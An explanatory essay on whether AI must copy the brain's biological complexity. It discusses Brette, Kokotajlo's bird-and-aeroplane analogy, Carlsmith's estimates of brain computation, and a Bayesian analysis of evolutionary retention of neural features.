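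Brette's *'The Brain, In Theory,' an excerpt* argues against the idea that evolution programmed the brain. Programmers write instructions to reach a goal, whereas evolution selects among random changes, most of them unspecific, such as one that makes the whole brain grow larger. The genome also doesn't list synaptic strengths, since it specifies proteins and constrains development.

He also objects to a common use of Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts's 1943 result that networks of simple on-off units can carry out any logical function if someone chooses the right connection strengths. In the model those strengths are parameters that the modeller sets from outside, whereas in a brain they are variables that change as part of the brain's own activity. A heap of transistors isn't a computer just because it could compute anything if somebody wired it up properly.

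This is a good argument against inferring that brains are computers from what network models can do. It matters less for AI, because an artificial network does have engineers outside it to set its parameters. A forecaster needs to know whether such a network can do what people do, and that may be possible even if Brette is right about brains.

His account of evolution also weakens the case for the complexity brake. If evolution doesn't work towards goals, a part's presence is weaker evidence that it has a purpose, and "precisely shaped" is too strong a description.

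### Kokotajlo's reply

The AI forecaster Kokotajlo argues in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021) that long lists of the brain's features are almost no evidence about when transformative AI (AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution) will arrive. Even if a simple network ten times the size of a brain, trained for ten times as long as a human lifetime, were enough to produce transformative AI, Kokotajlo writes, "my brain would still look the way it does".

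Evolution would have had good reasons not to use the simple design. A brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy, slow the animal down and make birth even more dangerous. A childhood ten times longer would give predators more chances to kill the animal, so instincts have to replace some experience. Evolution can also find refinements easily, because it tests millions of animals over millions of generations anyway. An animal with a capable but blank brain might pursue something other than reproduction, so much of the brain's complexity may exist to give the animal the right goals.

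The point about goals fits the large number of cell types in the hypothalamus and brainstem. The energy argument explains why brains are small for what they do, but not why they have so many genes, because an extra gene uses very little energy. Drift and lock-in, which Kokotajlo doesn't discuss, explain the large number of genes.

An objector therefore has to show both that transformative AI needs X and that engineers won't find a way to supply it soon after their networks are large enough and trained for long enough. Kokotajlo expects engineers to be able to search automatically through designs, borrow ideas from biology, and use scale to make the search easier. He claims that more designs work when networks are large, not that enlarging a bad design makes it work.

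Kokotajlo tries the test on data efficiency, the ability to learn from little experience. An objector would argue that running a company or leading an army offers few examples to learn from, so an AI that needs many would make expensive mistakes and fall out of date. They would add that researchers have tried for decades to make AI learn from less data, and that larger networks improve too slowly to close the gap. Kokotajlo calls this a good argument but does not accept it, partly because he suspects some of its claims are false.

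Later in 2021, Weirui Ye, Yang Gao and colleagues published EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari games. After about two hours of play per game, its median score across 26 games was slightly above that of human testers with similar practice. The success was narrow, since language models still need far more text than a child hears. But it shows that decades without progress are poor evidence that a capability will stay out of reach.

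### Birds, aeroplanes and engine power

Aeroplanes turned out not to need most of the features that birds had and machines lacked in the late 1800s. A sceptic at the time could have pointed out that birds flap, repair themselves, land on branches and soar for hours without moving their wings, and that nobody understood how they soared.

Kokotajlo suspected that engine power per unit of weight had been the key variable, and that powered flight came soon after engines matched bird muscle. He then had a research assistant collect figures for historical engines. The ratio rose steadily, and flight arrived at about the time it reached the level of bird muscle. The Wright brothers' 1903 engine produced about 12 horsepower and weighed about 180 pounds, or roughly 110 watts per kilogram. Kokotajlo estimated that human muscle produces about a tenth as much power for its weight as bird muscle, which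 helps explain why pedalling and flapping machines had failed.

Kokotajlo lists some gaps in the data. His assistant could not find figures for many engines, the bird value comes from one species, and most of the steam engine weights include the whole locomotive. He guesses that the engine was about half of that weight, which wouldn't change the trend much.

Power wasn't enough, however. Samuel Langley's aeroplane, also built in 1903, had an engine with about four times the Wrights' power for a similar weight, and it fell into the Potomac River both times it was launched. Unlike Langley, the Wrights had worked out how to control an aircraft in the air. Kokotajlo would reply that such insights determined who flew first but not the decade in which it happened.

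He may still underrate insight. He argued that a powerful enough engine makes flight easy, using the example of an imagined U-shaped craft with a rotor on each tip and a low centre of gravity to keep it upright. He later conceded that a low centre of gravity doesn't stabilise a hovering craft. Modern drones with several rotors stay level because sensors and a computer adjust the motors many times a second. Engineers in 1903 could not have built such a control system, however powerful their engines were.

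Critics have raised two other objections. One is that nuclear fusion suggests the opposite. Stars are the only natural example of sustained fusion, and a forecaster might have guessed from them that temperature was the key variable. In the 1990s researchers heated fusion fuel to more than ten times the temperature at the centre of the sun, but there is still no commercial fusion power station.

Fusion shows that it is easy to choose the wrong variable, because a reactor must also keep its fuel dense enough for long enough. But fusion doesn't support the argument from biological complexity. Gravity does a clear and necessary job in a star by holding the fuel together, and magnets have proved a difficult substitute. An objector would pass both of Kokotajlo's tests by showing that a feature of the brain also does a clear and necessary job and is hard to replace.

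The other objection is that flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, while only one lineage reached human-level intelligence. That may mean intelligence is much harder to produce, which is a fair reason to trust the aeroplane comparison less. It could also mean that the benefits of human-level intelligence rarely justify the energy and long childhoods it requires. In either case, a single example can't show which of its features were necessary. Insects and bats fly without feathers, so flight doesn't need them, but there is no second species with human-level intelligence to compare with humans.

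Machines are now the nearest thing to a second example of intelligence. The neuroscientist Thomas Naselaris told Quanta Magazine that AI researchers are "discovering new routes to intelligence" rather than re-creating human biology. Kokotajlo calls the history of flight weak evidence about AI timelines, but his argument about what an objector has to show doesn't depend on it.

### How much computation the extra mechanisms would add

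Even a mechanism that matters to the brain may not delay AI. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked how much the brain's mechanisms would add to the computation a machine needs. He consulted more than 30 experts for the report, which he wrote for Open Philanthropy.

He measured computation in floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. He looked for a number of operations per second that would be *enough* to do the brain's tasks, which may be far more than the minimum. Someone who counts the bricks in an old bridge learns that 100,000 bricks are enough for a bridge, but not whether 20,000 would do.

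Carlsmith estimates the brain's computation from the signals between cells, because processes inside a cell can affect a task only by changing the signals it sends. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spike per second on average. At 1 to 100 operations per arriving spike, modeling the synapses takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second.

Neurons also have to "decide" when to fire. Here the number depends on how much detail a model of the neuron includes.

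| Model of one neuron | Operations per neuron | Operations per second for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple artificial unit | 1 every 10 milliseconds | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich's spiking model, with two equations | 13 per millisecond | about 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks sodium and potassium channels | 120 per tenth of a millisecond | about 10¹⁷ |
| Deep network that imitates a simulated cortical cell | about 10 million per millisecond | about 10²¹ |
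| The detailed simulation of that cell | perhaps 10 billion per millisecond | perhaps 10²⁴ |

Carlsmith estimates that firing decisions take 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and thinks the top of this range is more than they need. The Hodgkin–Huxley model contains one kind of sodium channel and one kind of potassium channel. If a neuron had ten times as many kinds, each as hard to simulate, the top of the range would rise to about 10¹⁸. That is probably too high, because the neuroscientist Dong Song told Carlsmith that the channels' effects overlap so much that fewer equations can reproduce them.

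The branching dendrites could add more computation. Dario Amodei, then one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, made an argument that suggests a limit. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs, adding them takes 1,000 operations, and turning the sum into an output takes about 10 more, for 1,010 in all. If ten branches each add 100 inputs and transform the result before passing it on, the count rises only to 1,120. Because dendrites branch like a tree, there can't be more of these transformations than inputs, so the count can grow at most about elevenfold. The limit is looser for a model that updates synapses only when spikes arrive, because the branches might still need updating every millisecond.

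Carlsmith accepts that neuropeptides affect what the brain does but expects modeling them to add little computation, because their signals are slow and diffuse and neurons release them rarely. A neuron may need several hundred spikes to release one packet of peptide. If every neuron released a packet every three seconds, and each packet took 1,000 operations to model, the total would be about 3 × 10¹³ operations per second, near the bottom of the range. Some peptide signals in the worm are faster, but speed alone wouldn't raise this figure much.

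He reasons similarly about glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. In zebrafish, glial cells called astrocytes add up evidence that the fish's movements are failing, then make it stop trying. Glia can therefore affect behaviour, but a computer could do this job with a running total. The brain has about one glial cell per neuron, so even if each took as much computation as a neuron, the total would at most double. Glia also use far less energy than neurons, though a single human astrocyte may touch around two million synapses.

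Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ operations per second are probably enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ are needed at under 10%. Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second. So if he is right, the hardware to run such a system has existed for years. Training the system takes far more computation, and finding the right software may be very hard.

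The published figures still stand, though the page now carries a note that some of the content may be out of date. He discounted the 10²¹ estimate partly because its source, Beniaguev and colleagues' imitation of a rat neuron, was unpublished in 2020, but that work appeared in *Neuron* in 2021. Human cells have since proved harder to imitate than rat cells, which also suggests higher figures.

But the estimate treats every neuron as a large cortical cell. Most human neurons are cerebellar granule cells, which have only about four short dendrites each. Counting only the 16 billion neurons of the cortex gives about 2 × 10²⁰. That is still a lot of computation, so dendrites are a better reason for long timelines than peptides or channel variety.

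### Retention in numbers

Bayes' rule shows how far retention should move a forecaster. Let p be the forecaster's initial belief that any intelligent system needs a certain feature. Let a be the chance that evolution keeps a feature if that is true, and b the chance that it keeps one if it is false. Once the forecaster learns that evolution kept the feature, the belief becomes

p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

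If p is 10%, a is 0.99 and b is 0.9, the result is 0.099 / (0.099 + 0.81), or 10.9%, so retention adds less than one percentage point.

| Chance that evolution keeps an unneeded feature (b) | Starting from 1% | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1% | 10.9% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 18% | 66% |
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 52% | 91% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 92% | 99% |

The value of b matters most, and it is probably high. A feature is "unneeded" here if some intelligent system could do without it. An animal may still need that feature to breathe, avoid seizures or find a mate, and selection will then keep it.

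A forecaster can usefully separate features that animals need for reasons other than intelligence from features that are useless. Suppose the forecaster gives a 10% probability that any intelligent system needs a feature, 60% that only the animal needs it, and 30% that it is useless. Suppose also that evolution would retain the feature with probability 0.99, 0.95 and 0.01 in those three cases. Once the forecaster learns that evolution retained it, the probabilities become about 15%, 85% and under 1%. Retention is strong evidence that the feature does something for the animal, but most of the probability lost by "useless" shifts to "only the animal needs it".

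A forecaster can also count retention as evidence twice. Every feature of a living brain has been retained, so someone who arrived at the 10% by thinking about living brains has already used some of this evidence.

The objector could reply that the brain has many features and only one of them needs to be essential. If there are 20 independent features and each has a 10% chance of being essential, the chance that at least one is essential is 88%. Raising each feature's chance to 10.9% raises the chance of at least one only to 90%, so nearly all of it comes from the starting beliefs and the assumption of independence. The objector also still has to meet Kokotajlo's other requirement and show that engineers can't supply the essential feature, because otherwise it wouldn't delay AI.

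Retention would be stronger evidence if evolution usually discarded a feature once its supposed purpose had gone. Golden moles, which are blind and live underground, have lost many of the vision genes that sighted mammals keep. Biologists could look for the same pattern in lineages whose brains became much simpler. Suppose a channel gene repeatedly decayed in those lineages but survived in their relatives, and this pattern were ten times as likely if cognition needs the gene as if it doesn't. A 10% belief that cognition needs the gene would then rise to 53%. But this would be evidence about animal brains, and a machine might do the gene's job another way.

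### Five tests for a candidate feature

A forecaster who wants to know whether AI must copy a feature can ask:

- Do intelligent animals that evolved separately share it, although their common ancestor lacked it?
- Does removing it harm cognition while leaving the animal otherwise healthy?
- Can anyone state the computation it performs?
- Do machines without it fail at something that matters?
- Is there no cheap substitute?

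The last two tests matter most because they bear directly on machines. These tests give very different results for reward signals, the variety of potassium channels, and the layer 5 pyramidal cell (a large output neuron of the cortex).

| Test | Reward signals | Potassium channel variety | Layer 5 pyramidal cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate evolution | Partly | No link with intelligence | No, birds use other cells |
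| Selective harm | Unclear | Mixed for single channels | No clean test |
| Stated computation | Yes | Yes, mostly control of the cell | Proposals only |
| Machines fail without it | Yes, without any training signal | No | No |
| No cheap substitute | No, a few operations do the job | No | Possibly |

**Reward signals.** These have the clearest job. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave much like a quantity from machine learning, the reward prediction error:

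δ = r + γV′ − V

Here r is the reward the animal has just received, V is how much future reward it expected a moment ago, and V′ is how much it expects now. The discount γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose an animal expected 3 units, then saw a light that usually comes before a reward of 5. With γ at 0.9 and no reward yet, the error δ is 0 + 4.5 − 3 = 1.5. Because the error is positive, it strengthens whatever led to the light.

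Fruit flies also learn with dopamine, but they may have inherited this from an ancestor they share with mammals. Honeybees use another molecule, octopamine, to signal a sugar reward, which suggests that the reward signal matters more than the molecule that carries it.

Removing dopamine gives a less clear result. Mice that can't make dopamine barely eat or move, and they die within weeks without treatment. In 2005 Siobhan Robinson, Richard Palmiter and colleagues gave such mice caffeine to make them active and trained them in a T-shaped maze. Once the mice had dopamine again, they went to the side with the food, so they had apparently learned where it was without dopamine.

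A network learns nothing without a training signal to indicate which changes are improvements, but learning machines already have such signals. Language models learn mostly from errors in predicting text, and by Carlsmith's rough count, a reward-based learning rule takes only about 3 to 5 operations per synaptic update. It is still unclear whether machines need richer rewards than they have now, but that question is about which signal to use, not about chemistry.

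**Potassium channel variety** is the weakest candidate for copying. It doesn't follow intelligence across species, and losing a single channel has slowed learning in some mice and improved memory in others. The variety most likely keeps living cells stable, which a machine doesn't need. If an engineer wants a unit that fires in bursts or adapts to steady input, Izhikevich's two equations can produce either pattern with 13 operations per simulated millisecond.

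The **layer 5 pyramidal cell** is the hardest of the three to dismiss. Birds manage with different output cells, so intelligence doesn't seem to need this exact type. Silencing it in a mouse would cut off much of the cortex's output, so we would learn little from the damage about what makes the cell special.

The cell's function is also uncertain. It can fire a burst when a spike travels back up its dendrites just as signals arrive at their far end, so one proposal is that it might detect when signals from the senses agree with signals from other parts of the cortex. Language models work without any such cell.

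A network of about 900 simple units can imitate a cortical neuron, but a machine that needed one such network for every cortical neuron would require a lot of computation. The neuron itself may not do that much useful work, just as a hurricane can be hard to predict even with a supercomputer but couldn't do the supercomputer's other jobs.

Beniaguev and colleagues proposed finding out by teaching a single layer 5 cell a task that a deep network can learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Paul Christiano, another of Open Philanthropy's advisers, told Carlsmith that he was very sceptical it would work. If a cell did learn the task, estimates near 10²⁰ operations per second would become much more credible, and an objector would finally have a feature of the brain that is useful for thinking and takes a lot of computation to replace.
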